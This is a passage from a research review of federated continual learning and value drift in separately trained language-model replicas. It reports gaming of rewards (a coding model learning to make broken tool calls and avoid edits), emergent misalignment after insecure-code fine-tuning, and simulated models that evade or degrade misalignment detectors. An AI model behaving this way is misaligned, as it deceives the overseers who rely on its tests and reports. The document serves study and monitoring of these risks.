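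If clients can't store old data, they can train a generator to imitate it. In *FedGTEA* (Li and Bidkhori, 2026), each client trains an image generator along with its classifier. After every training step, the client also trains on generated images of the classes it has seen. The server averages the models, collects generated images, and trains the averaged model further on them. This training aims to match the previous shared model's outputs, keep the tasks' internal representations apart, and keep the model close to the average.

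On CIFAR-10, with five clients and five tasks, Federated Averaging scored 26.2% with 8.5 points of forgetting, Federated Averaging with generated replay scored 30.5% with 6.9 points, and FedGTEA scored 37.1% with 4.5 points. On CIFAR-100, with ten clients and ten tasks, FedGTEA scored 35.9% and Federated Averaging 23.4%. A generator also trains on a sequence of tasks, so it can forget how to generate examples from earlier ones.

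### Penalties and distillation

A client can also use the old model as a substitute for old data. Distillation, which can merge replicas, can also preserve earlier learning if the model learns to match a frozen copy of itself from the end of the previous task. The inputs are again hard to choose, since images from the new task may reveal little about how the frozen copy handled old ones. In CFeD, a 2022 method, the clients and the server distill from earlier models on a separate dataset they share. GLFC, from the same year, combines distillation with a few stored examples and corrects the gradients so that the many new examples don't outweigh the few old ones.

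Rankings of methods in this field depend heavily on the setup, and comparisons of GLFC with Federated Averaging have given opposite results. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Li and Bidkhori found that GLFC reached 33.1% accuracy and Federated Averaging 23.4%. Cha and colleagues, who started from a pretrained network and used five clients instead of ten, found that GLFC reached only 14.1% on IID data, while Federated Averaging reached 18.9%.

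A penalty on distance from the old model needs no inputs at all. Xu and Li (2026), in *Server-Proximal Aggregation for Federated Domain-Incremental Learning under Partial Participation*, apply the penalty at the server. Clients train as in Federated Averaging, and the server then blends the new average $\bar w$ with $w_{\text{old}}$, the final model of the previous task:

$$w\leftarrow\frac{\bar w+\lambda\, w_{\text{old}}}{1+\lambda}$$

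With $\lambda=0.45$, the old model makes up 31% of the blend in every round. If clients moved the model by the same amount each round, it would settle at a distance of $1/0.45\approx 2.2$ times that amount from $w_{\text{old}}$. The penalty therefore limits how much the model can change for a new task, however long training lasts.

Xu and Li ran one of the few tests on a language model. They trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, on three binary classification tasks in turn: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognizing duplicate questions, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The setup was largely the same as in their other experiments, which used eight clients, four per round. The table shows the results for the methods that could handle text.

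| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Federated Averaging | 65.2 | −7.0 |
| FedProx | 58.9 | −16.8 |
| Old-model penalty during local steps | 61.4 | −6.6 |
| Distillation from two earlier models | 69.2 | −5.5 |
| Old-model penalty at the server | 74.7 | −4.0 |

FedProx did worst, perhaps because its penalty pulls replicas toward the latest shared model, which may already have forgotten the old tasks. The penalty toward the old model worked much better at the server than during local steps, where it slowed learning of the new task. The differences in backward transfer are less certain than those in accuracy, since the server method's backward transfer of −4.0 has a standard deviation of 2.9.

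### Moving only in directions that old tasks don't use

If an update changes a network unit's weights only at right angles to the inputs it receives from the layer below on an old task, its response to those inputs stays the same. Suppose the old task's inputs to a unit with two weights are all multiples of $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the new task's gradient is $(5, 0)$. The part of the gradient along the old direction is $(1.8, 2.4)$. Subtracting it leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, and a step along this remainder doesn't change the unit's response to any old input.

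For a whole layer, the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ hold the directions to protect, and the projected gradient is

$$(I-\Phi\Phi^\top)\,\nabla F_i$$

In FedProTIP, clients find these directions when a task ends. Each client runs some of its examples through the shared model, records the inputs to every layer, and uses singular value decomposition to find their strongest directions. It sends those directions to the server, which combines them and removes duplicates. While learning the next task, all clients project every local step to remove the protected directions. An older method, federated orthogonal training (FOT), lets clients train freely and projects only the averaged update. This update also avoids the protected directions, but clients computed the rest of it on replicas that had moved along them, so it may not suit the projected model.

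Cha and colleagues tested these methods with five clients on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. The network was pretrained on ImageNet and received no information about the task at test time. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with forgetting in percentage points in brackets.

| Method | IID data | Skewed data ($\alpha=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Federated Averaging | 18.9 (63.2) | 15.8 (52.8) |
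| FOT | 46.9 (21.1) | 34.7 (18.1) |
| FedProTIP without task prediction | 52.3 (15.7) | 42.2 (14.9) |
| FedProTIP | 87.9 (1.3) | 81.9 (1.4) |

Projecting every local step kept more accuracy on skewed data than projecting the average. The largest gain came from predicting which task an input belongs to. FedProTIP does this by checking which task's protected directions best match the input's activations. In a related test at $\alpha=0.5$, it found the right task at least 97.8% of the time. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from confusing classes of different tasks, and the model could still largely tell classes apart within each task. This fits Shah and colleagues' result for FOT, which had only 1 point of forgetting when the model was given the task.

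Task prediction was less useful on harder data. On a collection of drawings, sculptures and other unusual pictures split into 20 tasks, it raised accuracy only from 22.8% to 25.6%. When all tasks shared the same classes and only the style of the pictures differed, it lowered accuracy.

Projection has limits that get tighter over time. Every task adds protected directions, and the combined set covers the directions of all clients, so varied clients use up the available room faster. Cha and colleagues also bounded how much an old task's loss can rise during $R$ rounds of a new task:

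$$g^2R\Bigl(\beta\,\eta K+\frac H2\,\eta^2K^2\Bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the largest gradient, $H$ is the largest curvature, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the old task's gradient lies in directions that updates can still take. Better projection lowers $\beta$. The other term doesn't depend on $\beta$ and grows with the square of $K$, so long local training can cause forgetting even with perfect projection.

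### Separate parameters and matched gradients

FedWeIT, a method from 2021, gives every task some parameters of its own. Client $i$'s weights for task $t$ are

$$w_i^{(t)}=m_i^{(t)}\odot B+A_i^{(t)}+\sum_j s_j A_j$$

$B$ is a base that all clients share, and $m_i^{(t)}$ is a mask that switches parts of it off. $A_i^{(t)}$ is a small set of parameters for this task alone. The sum adds task parameters $A_j$ from other clients, with weights $s_j$ that client $i$ learns during training, so a client can use knowledge from related tasks and ignore the rest. Loading the right parameters at test time requires knowing the task, and storage grows with the number of tasks.

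*Improving Generalization in Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning via Spatio-Temporal Gradient Matching* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham, 2025) tested FedWeIT with clients that work on unrelated tasks at the same time. On ImageNet split into 500 tasks of two classes each, FedWeIT took up 640 GB of disk space, while the paper's own method, STAMP, needed 0.15 GB.

STAMP keeps one model and looks for an update that suits several tasks. Two tasks' gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, because a small step against one gradient then raises the other task's loss. For example, if the gradients are $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, their average is $(1.5, 0.5)$, and a small step against the average lowers the first loss but raises the second. STAMP adds a correction to the average in the direction that most helps the task that would gain least. The length of the correction is a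 fixed fraction of the average gradient's length. With a fraction of one half, the corrected gradient is $(0.94, 1.06)$, and a small step against it lowers both losses.

Clients apply this matching to the gradients of their current and old tasks, estimating the old-task gradients from a few stored examples. The server applies it to the updates of different clients. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, matching at the server improved accuracy more, while matching on the clients reduced forgetting more.

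The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 with ten clients. LANDER generates old examples, and FedAS is a personalized method with no protection against forgetting.

| Method | Accuracy, 2 classes per task (%) | Forgetting | Accuracy, 20 classes per task (%) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated Averaging | 31.7 | 25.2 | 27.2 | 5.9 |
| FedAS | 58.2 | 56.1 | 40.2 | 30.7 |
| LANDER | 50.8 | 22.6 | 45.1 | 5.4 |
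| FedWeIT | 52.6 | 25.7 | 37.3 | 4.7 |
| STAMP | 52.8 | 24.3 | 41.3 | 5.4 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that STAMP improves accuracy and reduces forgetting the most, but FedAS has higher accuracy in one setting and LANDER does in the other. STAMP's stronger advantage is that it takes less time and sends less data. With 20 classes per task, LANDER took almost three times as long per round as STAMP and sent more than twice as much data.

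The FedAS figures also imply that the accuracy column can't be the average accuracy defined above. If old tasks have lost 56 points on average from a peak of at most 100%, their final accuracy can't average more than 44%. Over a long sequence of tasks, the reported 58.2% must therefore include results measured before later tasks caused forgetting.

### How small the tests are

Most of these experiments used 5 to 10 clients, far fewer than a federation of phones has. FedProTIP's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 81.1% when Cha and colleagues increased the number of clients from 5 to 20. Ojewale and colleagues tested up to 100 clients, but mostly with a network of 580,000 parameters, and their best method scored only about 8% on CIFAR-100 when the data changed over time. Experiments typically use ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, with images 32 pixels wide and sequences of 5 to 20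 tasks.

Pretraining makes results harder to compare. Cha and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-100, so some of what the network seems to learn over time may be knowledge it had from the start. Nguyen and colleagues avoided pretrained models for this reason.

None of these benchmarks includes a new task that changes the correct answer to an old input. Their new tasks bring new classes, new image styles or different questions about different text. Li and Bidkhori give the example of a photograph whose correct answer depends on whether the task is to name the object or the background color, but their task encoder receives only the images, so it can't tell those two tasks apart. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that FedProTIP may fail in this case too. The same problem arises when a client's users change their minds about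 what they want.

### When clients change task at different times

Nearly all of these tests move every client to a new task in the same round. Shah and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Ojewale and colleagues start each phase for the whole federation at once. Nguyen and colleagues give clients unrelated tasks, but the clients still switch tasks at the same time. Xu and Li's guarantees also don't cover slow clients or stale updates.

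In practice, the server may not be told when a client starts a new task. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning*, criticize most methods for assuming that the server is told in advance when new tasks will arrive and how many classes they contain. In their design, each client runs a detector that flags data unlike the model's training data, and the server groups the flagged data to estimate the number of new classes.

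When one client detects a new task, others may still be learning the old one. Suppose client 1 leaves task A at round 100 and client 2 at round 150. A penalty toward the old model, or distillation from it, needs a fixed copy from the end of A. If the server saves the copy at round 100, the penalty or distillation holds client 2 back while it is still learning A. If the server waits until round 150, client 1 trains for 50 rounds without that protection and overwrites what it learned from A.

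Projection would have a worse problem in the earlier example, where two clients learn tasks A and B in opposite orders. After the first stage, the server would protect the directions of both tasks. When client 1 then started B, the most useful directions would already be blocked, so it could add little to what the shared model had learned from client 2. The same would happen to client 2 with A.

Replay adapts more easily because each client can manage its own stored examples without a common task boundary. FlashbackCL also needs no signal that a phase has ended. It counts how often each class has appeared and multiplies each count by 0.97 every round. A class that stops appearing therefore keeps about 30% of its count after 40 rounds and gradually loses influence over distillation.

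It can also help if clients switch tasks at different times, because those still working on an old task keep training the shared model on it. This protection ends when the last such client switches or stops participating. After that, only stored examples, a saved model or protected parameters can preserve the task, and clients have to create them while the data is still available.

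## Checking whether values survive separate training

The closest evidence on whether replicas keep the same values comes from experiments that fine-tune copies of a language model on different data and compare their answers.

### Where a model's stances come from

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured values through the positions that models take. They collected 550 questions that call for a judgment, such as whether to stop immigration, spread evenly over 11 topics. At intervals during training, the model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o rated every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers, they agreed with 92% of the ratings. The model's value on a topic $T$ is the average probability $v(T)_s$ of each stance $s$, and the drift between two checkpoints $t$ and $t'$ is

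$$M_s = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

The team trained Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one of two public instruction datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca is synthetic. On these topics, 72% of WildChat's examples are neutral and 67% of Alpaca's are supportive. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model was much more likely to give neutral answers about immigration ($M=0.38$), and most of this change came in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca hardly became more neutral (0.01) but became more supportive (0.15). Scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU did not fall. Two replicas trained on different instruction data can therefore come to take different positions on a political question, even if nobody chose the data for its politics.

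Developers usually follow this stage with preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the preferred one. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this rarely changes the values already set, because the two answers in standard datasets tend to differ in style rather than stance. But in their own results on climate change, support rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, both common algorithms.

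The researchers then wrote pairs of opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When the pairs favored support for immigration, the algorithm DPO raised support by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged. PPO penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, and a weaker penalty allowed more drift. This penalty resembles the one in FedProx, but it acts on outputs rather than weights, and the reference model never changes.

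### Narrow training, broad change

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Copies trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code requested for legitimate purposes, did not show it on the standard questions.

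Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how common the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 insecure programs, and matching copies on secure ones. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, scored clearly lower than their secure-code copies in both training runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower, and Qwen3-235B 1.0 and 1.2. The effect tended to grow with model size. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in four large models, including the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Results on small models may therefore understate the problem for very large ones.

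Misalignment appeared late in training. In the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found it, the last checkpoint without measurable harm had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In one DeepSeek run, that checkpoint was at step 8 of 40. Stopping early would have avoided most of the damage, but knowing when to stop requires testing the checkpoints. A replica that trains for hundreds of local steps between checks could pass that point unnoticed.

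Mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22% if insecure code made up 20% of the data and 25% if it made up 90%. A federation that synchronized after every step, with insecure code in 20% of its examples, would probably behave similarly.

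Later training on good data did not fully remove the misalignment either. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a model first trained on insecure code seemed aligned on the standard questions. But with the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times as many as without it.

These experiments use unusually concentrated data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that some researchers argue narrow datasets are an unrealistic stand-in for full training, while others have shown that harmless material, such as outdated bird names, can shift how a model behaves in general.

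Ability tests can miss changes in a model's values. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers written in a malicious character, and the models' MMLU scores barely changed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Replicas can also influence one another without exchanging parameters if one trains on text that another wrote. In the experiments that introduced subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained words and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student picked up the preference when it started from the same model as the teacher, but usually did not when they started from different models.

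Replicas always share a starting model, so it matters how much the effect depends on that. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using 160-million-parameter Pythia models. They counted a transfer when the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student share | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in those runs (points) |
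|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Only the initial random parameters | 47% | 6.0 |
| Only the order of the pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer is far stronger with a shared starting point, though it doesn't require one. The first row shows copies of one pretrained model.

Researchers disagree about whether this would happen in a large model that updates all its weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student that had learned to favor wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. However, Tang and colleagues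 found transfer when they trained all the weights of their much smaller model.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait lasts through repeated copying. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it generate number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, then used that copy to generate numbers for the next, repeating this for ten generations. The owl-trained model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, the next generation in 56% and the tenth in 21%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The decay rates may not be typical, because the team chose two of its three starting models because they produced many usable number lists.

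Testing only a model's answers can miss a trait that remains inside the model. The tenth generation stopped mentioning owls when the default system prompt was removed. But Vo and colleagues had measured how learning to love owls shifts a model's activations, and the tenth generation's activations were still shifted in that direction on every prompt. Adding a tenth-generation student's own shift to the original model made that model mention owls even without a system prompt.

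*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 favorite colors and found that similar traits clustered, so a test for the teacher model's exact trait can miss a change in a related one.

### Merging and safety behavior

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged the tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models in proportions from 10% to 90%. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the base model's share grew, and settled near the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. Merging thus weakened the tuned models' caution but kept their knowledge. The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. However, this does not help someone who needs every replica to behave like the tuned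 version.

According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, blends of preference-tuned models often score better on preference measures than either parent. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safety-aligned one to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. The same method might repair a drifted replica, provided that the safety-aligned model has not drifted too.

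### When clients want opposite things

Little direct evidence exists about federated tuning on contradictory preferences, because the clients in Jiang and Sarkar's work never judged the same answers.

Let a single parameter $\theta$ determine how often a model refuses one kind of request, with refusal probability $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Suppose client $i$'s data prefers refusal in a share $p_i$ of its pairs. The standard preference loss is

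$$F_i(\theta)=-p_i\log\sigma(\theta)-(1-p_i)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\theta)\bigr)$$

Client $i$'s loss is lowest where $\sigma(\theta)=p_i$. Training on the pooled data of two equally large clients makes $\sigma(\theta)$ equal to the average of their $p_i$. If each replica first trains to its own minimum, the server averages their values of $\theta$ instead.

| Client 1 prefers refusal | Client 2 prefers refusal | Refusal rate, pooled training | Refusal rate, averaged replicas |
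|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 30% | 65% | 87% |
| 1% | 70% | 36% | 13% |

The client with the more one-sided preference gains influence, because raising a probability from 90% to 99% requires a large change in $\theta$. If all of a client's pairs express the same preference, its loss has no minimum and $\theta$ keeps moving throughout local training, so longer rounds give that client more influence. The numbers are only illustrative, because many parameters affect refusals in a real network. The example still shows that the balance between conflicting preferences can depend on $K$, which engineers usually choose for speed.

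### Models that keep updating after release

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on live use. The system turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests for regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, as often as every five hours.

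Composer learned two unwanted habits in this way, although Cursor had wanted only to make it more useful. The system originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor's monitoring caught this second shift, which would otherwise have sharply reduced how often the model edited code.

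This process includes no character training, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as training that shapes a model's personality, values and manner. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a developer could give a model a small amount of character training before each daily redeployment, but does not test this.

In a closer test, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several safety-tuned models on 60,000 samples of educational chemistry text. Scores on two tests of value alignment fell for every model, and the success rate of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals, rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original training, about 5% of the total, restored most of the value scores and brought the jailbreak rate back to about 2%. The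 experiment covered one round of further training, so it doesn't show whether the same amount of safety data would work after hundreds of updates.

Training that broadly reinforces good conduct may reduce the damage from later harmful training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in 5% of its reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. Its scores on three broad alignment tests fell by 0.07 to 0.16, while those of a model without reinforcement learning fell by 0.27 to 0.46. The team notes that reinforcement learning in general, rather than the rewarded traits, might explain the difference.

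### A procedure for comparing replicas

Someone responsible for several replicas can test them against a fixed set of situations. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) supports this approach. Checking small models against a fixed reference set after each stage of training revealed harmful changes that were not visible in task scores alone.

1. Write the situations. Include questions of judgment, requests that the model should refuse and cases where two aims conflict. Add versions that resemble each client's training data in format, subject and system prompt, since Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mostly in such contexts. Keep all of them out of the training data.
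2. Record the approved version. Sample many answers to each situation $x$, and have a judge model sort them into categories such as "refuses", "asks first" and "complies". This gives a share $q_0(x,s)$ for each category $s$. Keep the judge unchanged, or a change in the judge will look like drift.
3. Before each synchronization, pause learning and run the same test on every replica. Afterward, run it on the merged model, and on each client's complete model if the clients keep local parts.
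4. For each situation, calculate the distance between any two models $i$ and $j$:

$$d_{ij}(x)=\frac12\sum_s\bigl|q_i(x,s)-q_j(x,s)\bigr|$$

The divergence measure is 0 if the models behave the same way and 1 if their answers never fall into the same category. The check should compare the replicas with one another and every model with the approved version.

5. Test the situations with large distances again on fresh samples. If the difference remains, hold back the update, return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain with old safety examples.

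All these comparisons are necessary, as three invented cases show. The approved version refuses a certain request 90% of the time in each.

| Replica 1 | Replica 2 | Merged model | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The replicas drifted together |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | The replicas disagree, and the average hides it |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | The merge caused the change |

Comparing only the replicas would miss the problem in the top row, and testing only the merged model would miss the problem in the middle row.

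Sampling noise limits what the test can find. With 100 answers from each of two models that refuse 90% of the time, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points. A developer who flags every difference larger than two standard errors will flag about 27 of 550 unchanged situations by chance, which is why step 5 repeats the test. Rare behavior takes far more samples to detect, and a tester needs about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behavior that occurs in 0.41% of answers.

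Testing eight replicas and a merged model on 550 questions, with 100 answers per question from each model, takes 495,000 answers. A developer could run a small subset of the questions at every synchronization and the full set before each release.

The approved version also needs updating. *Beyond Static Models* describes continual alignment as a problem with a moving target, because laws, norms and users' wishes change. The distances can show that a model has changed, but people have to decide whether they wanted the change. If they did, they should approve a new reference version deliberately, since replacing the reference with the latest model after every merge would let small drifts add up unnoticed.

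### What happens between the tests

Each test examines a model at one moment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that official evaluators test a fixed model, so their results hold until the next update. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a system that keeps learning needs a different kind of evaluation, because its behavior depends on its experiences and copies with different users develop differently. They consider testing after every update ideal but infeasible when updates are frequent and specific to each user.

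They propose running copies through long simulated histories before release. Some histories would follow a script, some would include simulated people who react to the system, and some would let the system choose its own next step. At regular intervals, the testers would switch off learning and measure the system's abilities and tendencies. They could use these records to train a monitor to predict, from a deployed copy's current state and next inputs, whether its behavior will become undesirable.

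Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish between systems that adapt within a conversation, those that keep an external memory and those that change their parameters. Two replicas with identical weights can behave differently if their memories differ, and synchronizing the weights won't remove that difference. Tests of replicas should therefore load each one's own memory along with its weights.

Simulated histories have limits as well. Small differences in experience might grow until prediction fails, as with long-range weather forecasts. A system might also have several stable patterns of behavior, and the simulations might reach only some of them. So no number of good runs can rule out a problem, though a single bad run proves there is one. Pacchiardi and colleagues have not shown that current systems behave this way, and they treat it as an open empirical question.

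Their suggested remedies include learning rules that pull nearby states together, and a mechanism that pauses or reverses learning when behavior becomes hard to predict. They also suggest limiting how long a system accumulates experience to the period over which its behavior can be forecast reliably. Each broadcast in Federated Averaging resets the replicas, so developers could apply this limit by capping $K$ at the longest interval over which their forecasts have been accurate.

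## Whether parameter drift is evidence of value drift in large AI systems

For a very large AI whose parts learn separately for months, the case for value drift rests on an inference from smaller systems. It runs as follows:

1. The parts learn from different experience.
2. They synchronize rarely.
3. Replicas trained in this way diverge in their parameters.
4. The parameters carry the system's values.
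5. Therefore, the parts' values diverge.

Experiments on federated and decentralized training strongly support the claim that separately trained replicas diverge in their parameters. Engineers' design choices determine how much the replicas' experience differs and how often they synchronize. Parameters carry a model's values in a weak sense, because its response to a given input depends on them. But inferring value drift from parameter drift requires a stronger claim, that separate learning changes the parameters in ways that affect values. Parameter divergence alone doesn't establish this, since swapping hidden units changes many parameters without changing the model's behavior.

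### Different facts and different rewards

Parts of a system can learn different things without coming to disagree. If one part studies the oceans and another the geology of Mars, their facts describe one world and fit together. In *Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could learn everything it needs without coming into conflict with distant parts of itself, because learning makes it better at pursuing its goal without changing the goal.

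The argument assumes that the machine keeps its goal separate from its knowledge, which language models don't do. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* reports that learning a new fact can make a model apply it in unrelated contexts. The researchers tested several families of models on 1,320 unusual texts. They could predict the size of the effect from the probability that a model gave to a text's key words before training, and two changes to the training method reduced the effect by 50–95%. These results concern facts rather than values, but *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* raises the concern that a model might also revise its goals to fit new information.

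A more direct threat is that the parts' work may reward different conduct. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as the basis of one of three ways that learning on the job could change a model's values. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct, but after release the tasks come from whoever employs the model, and some may reward it. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or who work in sales and become more manipulative. A part that sells and a part that audits would face different rewards as well as different facts. The experiments on insecure code support this concern, since narrow training changed how models behaved far outside the training task.

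Another route is value systematization, in which a model comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. People do this when they move from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism and care mainly about maximizing welfare. According to the post, conflicts between goals, unfamiliar situations and changes in a model's picture of the world are likely to prompt such reasoning. For example, a model that values conscious welfare might conclude that consciousness doesn't exist. It could then keep caring about the ordinary concept, care about something else instead or decide that nothing matters. Two parts of a system might resolve the question differently even with the same facts and rewards. However, the post notes that several researchers disagree about how likely agents are to reflect on their highest-level goals.

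Values could also spread between copies through shared memory or weight updates. Alex Mallen, a researcher cited in the post, argues that long-term, influence-seeking values would spread especially well because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on. Critics expect short-term habits, such as cheating on the current task, to outcompete long-term plans. In either case, the spread makes the copies more alike, so the whole system's values could change without the copies diverging.

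Rare synchronization is also often a choice. Signal delay makes it unavoidable for parts that are very far apart or run extremely fast, but trillion-parameter replicas on Earth could exchange updates every few minutes over a 100-gigabit link. The post also argues that keeping each copy's learning separate would be inefficient.

### Internal change and changed answers

A model can change a great deal internally while its answers stay almost the same. *Delta N-gram* (2026) adds knowledge to a language model by writing to an internal memory indexed by short word sequences. After a series of six tasks, activations in the ninth layer had shifted by more than 180% on four of them, but the loss on answers to earlier tasks had not risen. In another test, activations reaching the output layer shifted by 24% on programming questions and 42% on mathematics. The loss on programming answers went from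 0.247 to 0.246, and the loss on mathematics answers fell from 0.904 to 0.846.

These tests covered knowledge and skills, so they don't show that the model would still refuse the same requests. The insecure-code experiments show the opposite case, in which a few dozen training steps broadly changed a model's behavior. The size of an internal change is therefore weak evidence of whether a model's values have changed, although a large change is a good reason to run behavioral tests.

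Behavior can also drift when the parameters don't change, so monitoring only the weights would not detect it. *Agent Drift* (2026) examines systems of language models that work together over long periods and attributes their drift to accumulated context and shared memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how drift can happen when an agent repeatedly summarizes its notes. For example, "usually prefers short reports" could become "prefers short reports" and then "never wants a long report".

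### The alignment drift hypothesis

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025), examine a stronger claim, which they call the alignment drift hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select for alignment using fixed and unreliable measures.

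The argument depends on selection. Each round of changes moves some copies away from their intended values. Developers detect some of these copies and correct or replace them, but copies whose misalignment escapes the tests remain. Suppose 1% of the aligned copies drift each week, and developers catch nine out of ten of these and replace them with aligned ones. The population then permanently loses 0.1% of its remaining aligned copies every week. After 1,000 weeks, about 37% are still aligned.

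Real drift rates may not be constant. Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how fast they drifted and whether tests could detect it. Replacement agents took their traits from the current population. Fast drifters disappeared first, so the expected time before an agent drifted grew steadily, and the aligned share fell only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. When slow drifters were rare at the start, misalignment had more time to build up and become undetectable.

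A second simulation used gradient descent on a model with four parameters, two of which described the detector's errors. Whenever the detector reported misalignment, training could lower the loss by making the model more aligned or the detector less accurate, and it did some of both. Random noise in the detector also led the model to suppress it. The model stayed aligned when fooling the detector reduced its capability enough. One commenter suggested designing detectors so that an AI has to become less capable to evade them.

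Clymer and colleagues also identify a weakness in their argument. Aligned models are rare among possible parameter settings, which suggests that random changes will destroy alignment, but misaligned models that hide their misalignment are also rare. Drift would favor hidden misalignment if such models occupied far more of the parameter space than aligned models, if low-loss paths connected the two, and if long training tended to end in the larger regions. The researchers know of no tests of these conditions.

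The evidence for the value drift hypothesis is mixed. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which received no training to be honest or harmless, produced mostly benign reasoning. In one small study, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on ordinary instructions and checked whether it would choose illegal, power-seeking actions in invented emails. Its behavior hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit the hypothesis. Overall, the researchers guess that the hypothesis is either false or describes a process too slow to matter, though it might fit more capable systems better.

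Another commenter argued that damage to a model's fine-tuning should return it toward the behavior of its pretrained version, which would make it incoherent but not hostile. On this view, bad goals that a model learns because its tasks reward them are a result of training rather than drift. The distinction matters for replicas because averaging them cancels independent random changes, as it does gradient noise, but preserves any change that most of their jobs reward.

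### Values have no joint objective

Values have no counterpart to the joint loss $F$, so developers can't measure value drift the way they would measure average drift at the optimum. *Beyond Static Models* warns that a single averaged model of preferences may be inadequate when values differ between cultures.

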